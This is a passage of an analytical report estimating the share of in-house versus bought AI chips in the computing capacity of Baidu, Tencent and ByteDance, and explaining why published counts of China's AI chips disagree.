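At the 2025 average of 30,000 yuan per card, 190,000 cards would bring in 5.7 billion yuan, well short of every forecast. For revenue to reach 8 billion yuan, the average would have to rise to 42,000 yuan. That could happen if outside customers bought more of the cards or if shortages pushed prices up. Shen told investors in August that China's supply of AI chips would probably stay tight for some time.

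A sixfold rise looks out of reach if JPMorgan meant only outside sales. At 60,000 yuan a card, 8 billion yuan of outside sales would require 133,000 cards, or 70% of the year's expected shipments. Baidu would then be buying a minority of the cards, only months after Reuters described it as the main buyer. Baidu's results can't settle this, because its revenue table doesn't list chips separately.

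The order book gives a similar picture. Dolphin Research estimated total orders, including Baidu's, at more than 200,000 cards. It subtracted its estimate of 60,000 deliveries in 2025, which left at least 140,000 for 2026. With IDC's figure of 116,000 deliveries in 2025, only about 84,000 would be left, roughly what Kunlunxin shipped by the end of June. Shipments in the second half would then depend on new orders, which may be one reason Kunlunxin reportedly asked investors in its listing to buy chips.

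Brokers may benefit from high forecasts, because investment banks earn fees from listings and share trading, and a chip company's valuation is often a multiple of its expected sales. Dolphin Research, for instance, multiplied its 8.4 billion yuan forecast by 10 to 15 to get a value of $12 billion to $18 billion. The reported $50 billion target is more than 40 times JPMorgan's forecast. Guosen recommended Baidu's shares in the same report that contained its forecast. This doesn't show that any particular broker inflated its numbers, but the forecasts should carry less weight than IDC's shipment counts.

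### Baidu's in-house share

The estimate uses the same method as the Alibaba estimate and starts from the 265,000 Kunlun cards shipped since the beginning of 2024. It excludes older cards and the new M100, which Baidu expected to be ready for volume production only by the end of 2026.

The revenue check suggests that Baidu kept 62% to 75% of the 2025 cards, so the central case assumes 65% for the whole period and the high case assumes 75%. The low case assumes 45%, which would apply if Baidu paid the same price as outside customers. Their share of the cards would then match their share of the revenue, which is over half.

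The average rating per card ranges from 0.20 to 0.35 H100e. The high end applies if every card is a P800 at its highest rating. The low end applies if half the cards are second-generation chips rated 0.13 and the rest are P800s rated only 0.26, the same as Cambricon's Siyuan 590. The central case uses 0.28, about halfway between the two.

Baidu's Nvidia holdings are the least certain input, as they were for Alibaba. The best available evidence is the US licence records, in which Baidu requested less than a third as many chips as Tencent and less than a twentieth as many as Alibaba. In the central case, Baidu has 6% of the older Nvidia chips sold legally in China and 3% of the other Nvidia cards shipped since January 2025. Its share of the Ascends is set at 1% because, like Alibaba, it has little reason to buy from Huawei.

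| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun cards in Baidu's data centres | 119,000 | 172,000 | 199,000 |
| H100e per Kunlun card | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Baidu's portion of older Nvidia chips | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Baidu's portion of other Nvidia cards | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Baidu's portion of Ascends | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Chips from other companies | 391,000 | 206,000 | 113,000 |
| Kunlun compute, H100e | 24,000 | 48,000 | 70,000 |
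| Compute from other companies' chips, H100e | 97,000 | 48,000 | 23,000 |
| **In-house share by units** | **23%** | **46%** | **64%** |
| **In-house share by compute** | **20%** | **50%** | **75%** |

In the central case, Kunlun's share of Baidu's AI chips is higher by compute than by units, the reverse of the in-house share at Alibaba. Kunlun cards are rated higher on average than Baidu's other cards, because most of the others are H20s and similar models rated at about 0.15 H100e. That rating undervalues the H20 for inference, so Kunlun's share of Baidu's practical inference capacity may be below 50%.

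No single assumption dominates the estimate. Changing both Nvidia assumptions from their low-case to high-case values, with the rest at their central values, raises the share from 39% to 59%. The same change raises it from 42% to 56% for the rating, from 41% to 56% for the Ascend assumption, and from 41% to 54% for the proportion of cards that Baidu keeps.

Shen's claim about inference makes the low case hard to believe. If inference took half of Baidu's compute, as it roughly did at OpenAI in 2025, and Kunlun supplied 80% of that half, the in-house share would be 40% even if Baidu trained nothing on Kunlun. The low case is still possible if the "vast majority" consisted mainly of small tasks.

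The approved H200s could lower Kunlun's share after mid-2026. If Nvidia had delivered all 43,000, the central estimate would have dropped from 50% to 35%. Few seem to have arrived, so the actual effect was probably much smaller.

Kunlun's share of Baidu's new compute is higher than its share of the total stock. Under the same assumptions about Baidu's purchases, the company added about 52,000 Kunlun cards in the first half of 2026. Nearly all recent cards should be P800s, so the central estimate rates each card at 0.30 H100e. The new cards therefore supplied about 16,000 H100e, compared with 7,000 from Nvidia and Huawei chips. That is an in-house share of 70%, with a range from 36% to 93%.

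### Why Baidu's share may exceed Alibaba's

In the central estimates, in-house chips provide 50% of Baidu's AI compute and 30% of Alibaba's. Baidu's share is higher mostly because it has bought less compute from other companies. It has about 62% as much in-house compute as Alibaba (48,000 H100e against 77,000) but only 27% as much from other companies' chips (48,000 against 177,000).

Alibaba's spending supports this assumption. In the June quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure was more than twice Baidu's revenue of 31.3 billion yuan, so Baidu could not have bought chips on a similar scale. Baidu's in-house share would fall to Alibaba's 30% only if Baidu held about 110,000 H100e of other companies' chips, more than 60% of Alibaba's estimated holding.

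It also helps that Baidu had its first Kunlun chip in mass production in early 2020, and that the P800 is faster on paper than T-Head's Zhenwu 810E, so Baidu needs fewer cards for the same compute. If Kunlun cards were rated at only 0.175 H100e each, like T-Head's in the central case, Baidu's share would be 39%, still above Alibaba's.

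## What do Tencent and ByteDance run on?

Tencent and ByteDance run almost entirely on chips that other companies design. Both have started buying many more Chinese chips, so the domestic share of their compute is rising, but their in-house share has barely moved. In mid-2026, their own AI chips probably supplied less than 5% of the compute that each firm owned in China, and possibly almost none. Chinese chips of all kinds supplied perhaps a quarter of ByteDance's compute and a third of Tencent's, although the Tencent figure is close to a guess.

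### What Tencent says about its chip supply

In August 2025, Tencent's managers told analysts that it had enough chips to train and upgrade its models and several options for inference chips (GMT8 Press, *Tencent (00700) Q2 earnings call*). The next quarter, Tencent (2025) reported that its capital expenditure had fallen 24% to 13.0 billion yuan. Yicai Global reported that managers blamed the supply of AI chips and said their strategy had not changed. It quoted president Martin Lau as saying that Tencent had "a sizable reserve of top accelerators". Lau also said that Tencent put its own teams ahead of cloud customers when chips were scarce, which slowed the growth of cloud revenue (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*). Tencent was therefore still relying on Nvidia chips it had bought earlier.

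Spending rose sharply in 2026. The full-year figure for 2025 comes from The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), and the 2026 figures from its *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

| Period | Tencent's capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 79.2 billion yuan |
| First quarter of 2026 (derived) | 31.9 billion yuan |
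| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8 billion yuan |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 billion yuan |

Chinese chips probably account for much of the increase in Tencent's spending. In August 2026, Tencent's managers expected to spend more in the second half as more Chinese-designed chips became available, according to the automated summary in SentiSense's *Tencent Posts Q2 Revenue Growth, But AI Spending Drives Earnings Miss* (2026). Nvidia's H200 can account for only a small part of the increase, because sales to all Chinese buyers in the three months to October were about 16 billion yuan, a fifth of what Tencent alone spent in roughly the same period. Tencent expects spending to stay near this level through 2027 and decline in 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*.

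On the November 2026 call, chief strategy officer James Mitchell said that Tencent's cloud business mainly ran inference, and that its more efficient models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. HK01 similarly reports that Tencent can use domestic chips for the computing behind its cloud revenue. Both statements describe what Tencent could do, so they don't show that most of its cloud already runs on Chinese chips. Mitchell was also reassuring investors about the new US rule on renting chips abroad. Lau said on the same call that the rule would probably slow development of Tencent's next model, which suggests that training still depends on foreign chips.

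Tencent also prepays for compute. Its third-quarter free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been 16.9 billion without these prepayments, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. The prepayments therefore came to 86 billion yuan.

Huawei's new Ascend 950PR costs 50,000 to 70,000 yuan per card, according to dearhueman, an AI news site that credits Reuters. At those prices, the 86 billion yuan would buy 1.2 million to 1.7 million cards, two to three times as many as Huawei shipped to all customers in the first half of 2026. That is implausible, so the money must also cover other things, such as complete servers, rented capacity or deliveries spread over several years.

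### How many Zixiao chips could Tencent have?

Tencent unveiled Zixiao, its own inference chip, in 2021. The published extracts from IDC's count do not list Tencent among the vendors, but they put an upper limit on how many Zixiao chips it could have shipped.

Bernstein Research estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each held about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026). The loosest limit is therefore the remaining 20% or so, shared by everyone else, including T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon. IDC's 2025 count gives a tighter limit of 341,000 cards for all the smaller Chinese designers combined.

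IDC's figures imply that designers other than Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped only about 51,000 non-GPU accelerators in the first half of 2026. If IDC classes Tencent's Zixiao as a non-GPU accelerator, as the chip's purpose suggests, Tencent shipped at most that many Zixiao chips in the period. If each is rated at 0.15 H100e, similar to an H20, 51,000 chips would supply about 7,700 H100e.

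The limit isn't strict, because the four firms' individual shares add up to less than IDC's combined figure for them and would leave 126,000 for the others. IDC could also miss chips that Tencent orders from a manufacturer and installs itself. But either group would also include chips from other designers, such as Enflame, a Shanghai company in which Tencent holds a minority stake. Enflame's chips are domestic, but they aren't Tencent's in-house chips.

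### Tencent's in-house and domestic shares

The estimate covers chips that Tencent owned in China in mid-2026 and uses the same national totals as the estimates for Alibaba and Baidu. Nobody has published Tencent's share of any of these totals. The central case gives Tencent 15% of the older Nvidia chips, less than Alibaba's 20%, because Tencent has spent less on data centres. It also gives Tencent 3% of all Ascends and 50,000 cards from other Chinese designers, at 0.20 H100e each. Its figure of 10,000 Zixiao chips is a placeholder. The high case uses 50,000, close to IDC's limit for the first half of 2026.

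| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's portion of older Nvidia chips | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Tencent's portion of other Nvidia cards | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Tencent's portion of Ascends | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Other Chinese cards bought | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Zixiao chips | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Nvidia compute, H100e | 131,000 | 91,000 | 58,000 |
| Compute from bought Chinese chips, H100e | 13,000 | 42,000 | 104,000 |
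| Zixiao compute, H100e | 0 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| **Domestic share by compute** | **9%** | **32%** | **66%** |
| **In-house share by compute** | **0%** | **1%** | **4%** |

The central estimate of Tencent's total, 134,000 H100e, is 53% of Alibaba's. That is plausible, because Tencent's capital expenditure was 46% of Alibaba's in the second quarter of 2025, and its capital expenditure for all of 2025 was 63% of Alibaba's for the year to March 2026.

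Changing only the assumed number of Ascends Tencent bought moves the domestic share of its compute from 19% to 51%. The in-house estimate is much less uncertain, because even if Tencent had made all 126,000 cards in the larger IDC remainder, Zixiao would supply only about 12% of its compute.

### What ByteDance had at the end of 2025

The evidence on ByteDance's chips is more detailed, but the company publishes no accounts that could confirm it. 聯合新聞網 reports, without naming a source, that ByteDance held nearly 120,000 Nvidia A100s, A800s and H800s and nearly a million H20s, L20s and L40s at the end of 2025. The L20 and L40 are cheaper Nvidia cards.

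These numbers are high but plausible. ByteDance would hold 28% of the 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s ChinaTalk estimates China bought. The million cheaper cards would be about 31% of the 3.2 million Nvidia cards China bought in 2024 and 2025, counting about a million H20s in 2024 and IDC's figure of 2.2 million cards in 2025. TechRadar described ByteDance as China's largest H20 buyer. At ChinaTalk's average of about 0.5 H100e per card for the older group and 0.15 for the cheaper cards, the total comes to about 210,000 H100e.

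ByteDance's holdings of Chinese chips were small. 聯合新聞網 lists Cambricon, Ascend, Hygon and Kunlun cards, in quantities from a few thousand to tens of thousands. ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by that July, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance reportedly trains new AI model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia* (2024). TechNode (2025) put its Ascend purchases in 2025 at nearly zero. Unless Huawei caught up late in 2024, it left much of the order undelivered.

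### Turning ByteDance's spending into chips

The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance spent roughly 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion in 2026 if it could buy H200s. Rajan relayed the report for Reuters, which could not immediately verify it. The table converts these and other reported sums into chip counts, using Epoch's price ranges for Nvidia models. The lower H200 price, $20,000, comes from a Financial Times report carried in The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*.

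| Reported spending | Price per chip | Chips it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Over $2 billion on H20s, 2024 | $10,000–13,000 | 150,000–200,000 |
| 85 billion yuan ($12.1 billion) on Nvidia chips, 2025, if all H20s | $10,000–13,000 | 930,000–1.2 million |
| The same sum, if all H100s or H200s | $22,000–30,000 | 400,000–550,000 |
| 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on H200s, planned for 2026 | $20,000–30,000 | 480,000–710,000 |
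| Over 40 billion yuan on Ascends, planned for 2026 | 50,000–70,000 yuan | 570,000–800,000 |

ByteDance cannot have spent the 85 billion yuan on H20s alone. China bought only about half a million H20s in 2025, worth about $5.7 billion at Epoch's average price, which is less than half the reported sum. The rest would have to be other Nvidia cards, servers or chips for data centres abroad.

The 85 billion yuan may also belong to a different year. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion* describes it as ByteDance's spending on Nvidia chips in 2025. The Standard and 聯合新聞網 place it in 2026, and 聯合新聞網 describes it as the part of a 160 billion yuan budget set aside for buying and developing AI processors. A February 2026 Reuters report fits the later date. It said more than half of that year's AI procurement budget of over 160 billion yuan would go to Nvidia chips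 and ByteDance's own chip, and 85 billion is 53% of 160 billion.

Most of the H200 plan never happened. According to Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, Beijing still had not approved imports in May 2026, and ByteDance had given Chinese chips a larger share of its budget. Even if ByteDance had later bought every H200 that Nvidia sold in China before halting shipments (at most about 160,000), it would have spent only about a quarter of the 100 billion yuan. The Financial Times had expected an initial purchase of 20,000 chips, costing about $400 million.

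The Ascend budget is probably a better guide to what ByteDance added, but only if Huawei could deliver. An order of 570,000 to 800,000 cards would at least equal Huawei's total shipments in the first half of 2026. If the 950PR's 8-bit speed is half the 4-bit speed that dearhueman lists, each card rates about 0.39 H100e. The full order would then supply 220,000 to 310,000 H100e, more than all the Nvidia compute ByteDance held in China at the end of 2025. Huawei's new chips could therefore greatly raise the domestic share of ByteDance's compute even if ByteDance installed none of its own chips.

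ByteDance also reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from another Chinese supplier, Shanghai's Iluvatar CoreX (Chen (2026), *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). Analysts think Iluvatar is the smaller Chinese chip designer best placed to gain from ByteDance's spending (Liu (2026), *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*).

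### Why dividing total spending by price fails

Dividing ByteDance's whole capital budget by a chip price gives a much worse estimate than dividing a chip order. Feng reported a 2026 budget of more than 200 billion yuan. At 60,000 yuan per card, that would buy 3.3 million Chinese cards, or about 70% of the AI cards that IDC's growth forecast implies for all of China that year.

Much of ByteDance's AI budget goes abroad. Its overseas projects include a $25 billion one in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. The Thai project alone costs most of a year's budget, although ByteDance will presumably spread the spending over several years. The company also pays billions of dollars to lease capacity overseas, which provides compute without adding to the chips it owns.

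ByteDance's budget, like Alibaba's, pays for more than AI chips. At Epoch's prices, an H100 costs 17% to 59% more as part of a server than alone, so dividing the budget by the chip price overstates the number of chips by the same percentage. Higher memory costs increase the overstatement, and one of Feng's sources gave them as a reason for the larger budget. ByteDance can therefore spend more without getting more chips.

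ByteDance's 2026 budget is uncertain. Later in May, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that the company was discussing spending 400 billion to 500 billion yuan, more than twice Feng's figure, and that it adjusted its plans at least quarterly.

### ByteDance's own AI chip

ByteDance has a large chip programme but shows little sign of volume production. In early 2026 it had more than 1,000 chip staff, over 500 of them working on AI chips, according to 聯合新聞網. The American Bazaar relayed a report that ByteDance's processor matched the H20 at a lower cost and was nearing tape-out, when a designer sends the finished design for manufacturing.

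Reuters reported the production target in February 2026. ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung to manufacture an inference chip, codenamed SeedChip, and planned to make at least 100,000 in 2026 and eventually up to 350,000, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance to launch AI chip, negotiating production with Samsung* (2026). A ByteDance spokesperson called the information inaccurate but did not say which part was wrong.

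The latest report makes the target look unlikely. ByteDance's AI chip reached tape-out in 2026 but performed below expectations, and the team is now developing a successor, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), which relays a report from the Chinese outlet LatePost. TechNode gives no production figure.

ByteDance has had more success with CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. It has used an early version of its own CPU since late 2025 and is developing a new one with the American chipmaker Qualcomm for mass production in the second half of 2027, according to Chen (2026), *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*. CPUs don't count as AI chips here, so they don't add to the in-house share.

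### ByteDance's in-house and domestic shares

The estimate starts from 聯合新聞網's Nvidia count and adds assumed shares of the 678,000 Nvidia cards and 572,000 Ascends shipped in China in the first half of 2026. The central case assumes ByteDance received 20% of the Ascends, or 114,000 cards, well below half of its reported order for the year. The high case also includes all 100,000 of ByteDance's own chips from the plan Reuters reported, rated at 0.15 H100e each. Including all of them is deliberately generous because the plan covered the whole year.

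| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's portion of new Nvidia cards | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Chinese cards held at the end of 2025, at 0.30 H100e | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| ByteDance's portion of new Ascends | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| H100e per new Ascend | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Other new Chinese cards, at 0.20 H100e | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| ByteDance's own AI chips | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
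| Nvidia compute, H100e | 230,000 | 220,000 | 215,000 |
| Compute from bought Chinese chips, H100e | 17,000 | 74,000 | 165,000 |
| Compute from its own chips, H100e | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| **Domestic share by compute** | **7%** | **25%** | **46%** |
| **In-house share by compute** | **0%** | **0%** | **4%** |

In the central case, Chinese chips supplied 7% of ByteDance's compute at the end of 2025 and 25% six months later. They made up 85% of the compute ByteDance added during those six months, and none of the added compute came from in-house chips.

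The estimate of the domestic share deserves moderate confidence at best, because it depends on an unattributed Nvidia count and a guess about Huawei's deliveries. It also covers only chips that ByteDance owns in China. If ByteDance also used half of the 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent abroad, the domestic share of all the compute it uses would fall to about 9%.

ByteDance has at least shown that it can use Chinese chips for demanding work. According to 聯合新聞網, Zhu Wenjia, a manager of its Seed model team, said in December 2026 that the company had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models, released in 2025, on domestic chips and would train larger models on them. Alibaba, by contrast, is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*.

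### Evidence against a near-zero in-house share

The best evidence that ByteDance uses more of its own chips comes from early 2026, when 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, relayed a report that several of the company's early chip projects had entered volume deployment. The report does not separate AI chips from CPUs, video processors and network chips. The CPU fits the description of an early project in volume deployment, and the others might too. ByteDance's video processors also help with content review, so a definition of AI chips broad enough to include them could give the company a noticeable in-house share.

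ByteDance might still have installed some of the disappointing 2026 chips for simple inference while it worked on the successor. Chen notes that the company has never publicly disclosed its progress on chips, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it didn't install them.

To reach an in-house share of 10%, though, ByteDance would need about 220,000 chips as fast as an H20. That is one and a half times what T-Head shipped in the first half of 2026 and more than four times the 51,000 non-GPU cards that remain in IDC's count for all the smaller designers combined. IDC could miss some chips that ByteDance installs itself, but probably not that many. A share of 2% or 3% would take only 40,000 to 60,000 chips, which outsiders could more easily overlook.

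## Why do the published figures disagree?

Published counts of China's AI chips often differ by a factor of two or more, mostly because sources count different things. They disagree about three figures that affect the in-house share: how many cards Chinese designers shipped, how many Nvidia cards reached China, and how much compute China has in total. Using the same definitions eliminates the difference in total compute and explains much of the difference in Chinese cards. The Nvidia figures agree only if Chinese buyers took more than a million of Nvidia's less powerful cards in 2025, which nobody has confirmed.

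### Chinese-made cards: 0.9 million or 1.65 million

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 for 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million. The table removes cards from IDC's count in the order a performance limit would probably exclude them, then lowers the Huawei figure.

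| Step | Chinese cards, 2025 |
|---|---|
| IDC's count | 1,650,000 |
| Remove the smaller designers (341,000) | 1,309,000 |
| Remove T-Head (265,000) | 1,044,000 |
| Use Bernstein's 700,000 for Huawei instead of IDC's 812,000 | 932,000 |
| DIGITIMES's implied total | 900,000 |

The first step removes slightly too much because the smaller designers include Hygon, which DIGITIMES names among Huawei's competitors. T-Head comes next because its 810E has the lowest specified performance of the leading Chinese chips, at 0.15 to 0.20 H100 equivalents compared with about 0.34 for Huawei's 910B.

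DIGITIMES also names T-Head as a competitor, so it may have counted T-Head's cards in 2025. Its Huawei figure would then be only about 400,000, half of IDC's. That is possible, since Epoch AI's collection of 2025 estimates ranges from 200,000 Ascends (the US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The "high-end" limit therefore explains roughly 45% to 80% of the gap, and a lower Huawei count probably explains most of the rest.

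IDC and DIGITIMES are much closer on 2026. IDC's first-half figures for the five designers that DIGITIMES names add up to about 954,000 cards, or 1.9 million over a full year at the same pace. That is 90% of DIGITIMES's forecast. Huawei's 572,000 cards would come to 1.14 million at that pace, or 54% of the forecast, which fits DIGITIMES's expectation that Huawei will take more than half.

DIGITIMES's growth rate is steep because its 2025 figure is low, and the rate can't be applied to anyone else's 2025 figure. Applying 136% growth to IDC's 2025 count of 1.65 million Chinese cards would give 3.9 million in 2026, more than 80% of all the cards IDC expects in China that year. But Nvidia alone shipped 34% of the cards in the first half.

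### Nvidia cards: 2.2 million or 0.5 million

IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards for 2025 is about 1.7 million higher than estimated H20 sales that year. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025 (Nvidia, 2025), or about 400,000 chips at Epoch's average price of $11,400. Sales in January, before that quarter began, bring the 2025 total to about 500,000. The US licensed some H20 sales again in August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from them, or roughly 5,000 chips.

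Some of the difference could be H20s that Nvidia sold in late 2024 and server makers delivered to users in 2025. A three-month delay would carry over about a quarter of the million H20s sold in 2024, or 250,000. Delays can't explain much more, because China bought about 1.5 million H20s in total. Even if IDC had counted all of them in 2025, it would still have needed another 700,000 cards to reach its total.

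Smuggled chips add a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 280,000 chips in 2025, with a 90% range of 110,000 to 751,000. Epoch also reads ChinaTalk's model as giving 216,000 chips, compared with 125,000 if all of them were B200s. IDC hasn't said whether it counts smuggled chips, and even the top of Epoch's range would cover less than half of the 1.7 million.

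The $4.6 billion includes H20 sales to buyers in any country, so sales routed through other countries cannot explain the missing H20s. Such sales could only add other models, and the smuggling estimates would already include any that were restricted.

| Nvidia cards in China, 2025 | Cards |
|---|---|
| IDC's count | 2,200,000 |
| H20s that Nvidia sold in 2025 | 500,000 |
| H20s from late 2024 that arrived in 2025 | 0–250,000 |
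| Smuggled chips | 0–280,000 |
| Left over for lesser cards | 1,170,000–1,700,000 |

Only lower-end cards, such as the L20 and L40, could account for a gap this large. Epoch counts L40 sales as zero because it lacks data, and it leaves out gaming GPUs, which some AI developers also use. ByteDance alone reportedly held nearly a million H20s, L20s and L40s at the end of 2025.

Nvidia's accounts leave room for that many cards, but not much. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong paid it $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026. About $4.7 billion of that was for H20s, leaving about $15 billion. At a hypothetical $4,000 each, 1.17 to 1.7 million lesser cards would cost $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion.

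Some of the $15 billion was for goods that never went to China. During that year, Nvidia switched from assigning revenue by shipping destination to assigning it by the customer's headquarters, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Epoch put China at about 13% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, while Nvidia's restated figures give 19%. The difference, about $8 billion, is probably mostly sales to Chinese companies that Nvidia had booked under other countries. If a similar proportion went elsewhere the next year, about $8.5 billion would remain for lesser cards, gaming, networking and car chips combined, so the lesser cards would have to be cheap.

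The first half of 2026 is a cleaner test because Nvidia was selling China almost no flagship chips, yet IDC still counted 678,000 Nvidia cards. H200s brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, which is at most about 40,000 chips. Smuggling at Epoch's median estimate of the 2025 rate would have added about 140,000. That leaves roughly 500,000 cards of other kinds.

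Nvidia's guidance casts doubt on this explanation. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter, and the L20 and L40 are data-centre products. But the forecast was too cautious, as Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales. It therefore doesn't prove that sales of less powerful cards had stopped. IDC might also be counting gaming cards that buyers put in servers, or old stock that distributors were still selling. Settling the question would take a breakdown by model, which IDC has not published.

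The rating assumed for the Nvidia cards has only a small effect on the in-house share. If 1.17 million of them had half the H20's rating, T-Head's and Kunlunxin's share of the compute shipped in 2025 would rise from 6.0% to 6.6% in the low case.

### Total compute: 1.16 million or 2.8 million H100e

Epoch estimates that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a figure that The New York Times published and Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes. ChinaTalk's total is about 2.8 million.

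The smaller figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains. Adding ChinaTalk's estimates for the chips it omits removes the difference.

| | H100e | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for China | 1,160,000 | |
| Chinese designers other than Huawei | 204,000 | 12% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 452,000 | 27% |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 61% |
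| Sum | 2,842,000 | |
| ChinaTalk's total, from its parts | about 2,840,000 | |

The totals match closely because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei figures from Epoch, so the match doesn't independently confirm either one. Using Epoch's median for smuggled chips would raise the total to 3.05 million. For rented compute alone, ChinaTalk's low and high estimates differ by 1.2 million H100e, about 70% of the whole gap.

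Accurate citations of Epoch AI from a few weeks apart can also give quite different shares for China, because Epoch revised its figures twice in April 2026. According to its changelog, on 15 April it corrected a double count of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, and on 30 April it added smuggled chips. China's 1.16 million H100e is 5.5% of the old world total of about 21 million and 5.8% of the corrected 20 million. Including the smuggled chips raises China's share to 9.1%.

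Epoch's China figure omits chips from T-Head and Kunlunxin. Dividing ChinaTalk's 96,000 H100e for those two companies by Epoch's figure would give an in-house share of 8.3% instead of 3.4%.

### Recurring causes

The same few differences in counting appear throughout the published figures.

| Difference | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Packages or dies (the pieces of silicon inside) | Nvidia's "6 million" Blackwell GPUs are 3 million packages | 2 times |
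| Produced or sold | Cambricon's 2025 output grew 410%, its unit sales 202% | 2 times |
| Half-year or full year | Chinese designers' share was 35% in the first half of 2025 and 41% for the year | 1.2 times |
| Units or compute | T-Head and Kunlunxin shipped 9.5% of cards in 2025 but about 6% of compute | 1.6 times |
| Inside China or available to Chinese firms | ChinaTalk's total without and with rented compute | 1.6 times |
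| Copying error | T-Head's 265,000 cards became 256,000 | 3% |

Published figures can disagree because some sources count dies and others count chips. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei bought more than 2 million dies through shell companies. ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million Ascend chips, but 650,000 of them are 910Cs, which hold two dies each, so the total is about 1.9 million dies.

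Production exceeds sales when a company builds up stock and falls below sales when it sells that stock off. According to Epoch, Cambricon made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000, then made nearly 128,000 in 2025 and sold about 117,000, so its output grew about twice as fast as its sales. For Huawei, the delay starts during manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Huawei's manufacturer needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend. An estimate based on wafers started in mid-2025 would therefore count chips that Huawei could not ship until 2026.

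Figures can also disagree because sources label years differently. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, so it covers almost the same months as IDC's calendar 2025. Comparing it with IDC's 2026 figures would mean comparing periods about a year apart.

Shares are harder to compare than totals because writers often don't say what total they are dividing by. Bernstein Research put Nvidia and Huawei at about 40% each of China's 2025 market, while IDC put them at 55% and 20%. At the higher ratings for each company's chips, Nvidia's cards supplied 40% of the compute shipped that year and Huawei's 39%, so Bernstein's figures could be consistent with IDC's if Bernstein measured something closer to compute or money than cards. DIGITIMES gives China 13% of the world total and Epoch gives it 5%, but DIGITIMES's figure is Chinese vendors' share of the high-end units that companies will ship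 in 2026, while Epoch's is Chinese owners' share of all the compute installed by the end of 2025.

Treating the number of chips as a measure of compute can also distort a careful estimate. ChinaTalk counted every chip in the 2024 smuggling estimate as one H100e, but Epoch found that about a third of the chips in the original model were older A100s, which lowers the estimate to about 103,000 H100e.

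Copying errors are usually smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* printed T-Head's 265,000 cards as 256,000. It also called all 1.65 million Chinese cards "AI GPUs", which is more misleading because IDC leaves most Huawei, T-Head and Kunlunxin chips out of its GPU total. Epoch's smuggling report dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025, a year too early. Reports that put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero make sense for legal sales of advanced chips, but not for all the cards that reached Chinese buyers.

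### Who gains from a high or low figure

T-Head and Kunlunxin both have reasons to appear large. T-Head's listing could raise $2 billion to $3 billion, according to The Standard's *Alibaba plans to spin off chip unit T-Head* (2026). The month T-Head applied to list, Alibaba called the new V900 the most powerful AI chip in China but did not publish the chip's computing speed.

The companies' bias is mainly in what they choose to disclose. Alibaba's total for Zhenwu shipments is lower than the one attributed to IDC, so there is no sign that Alibaba inflated it. But a cumulative total is flattering to publish because it can only rise. The prospectuses should be more reliable, because Hong Kong law makes a company and its directors liable for false statements in them.

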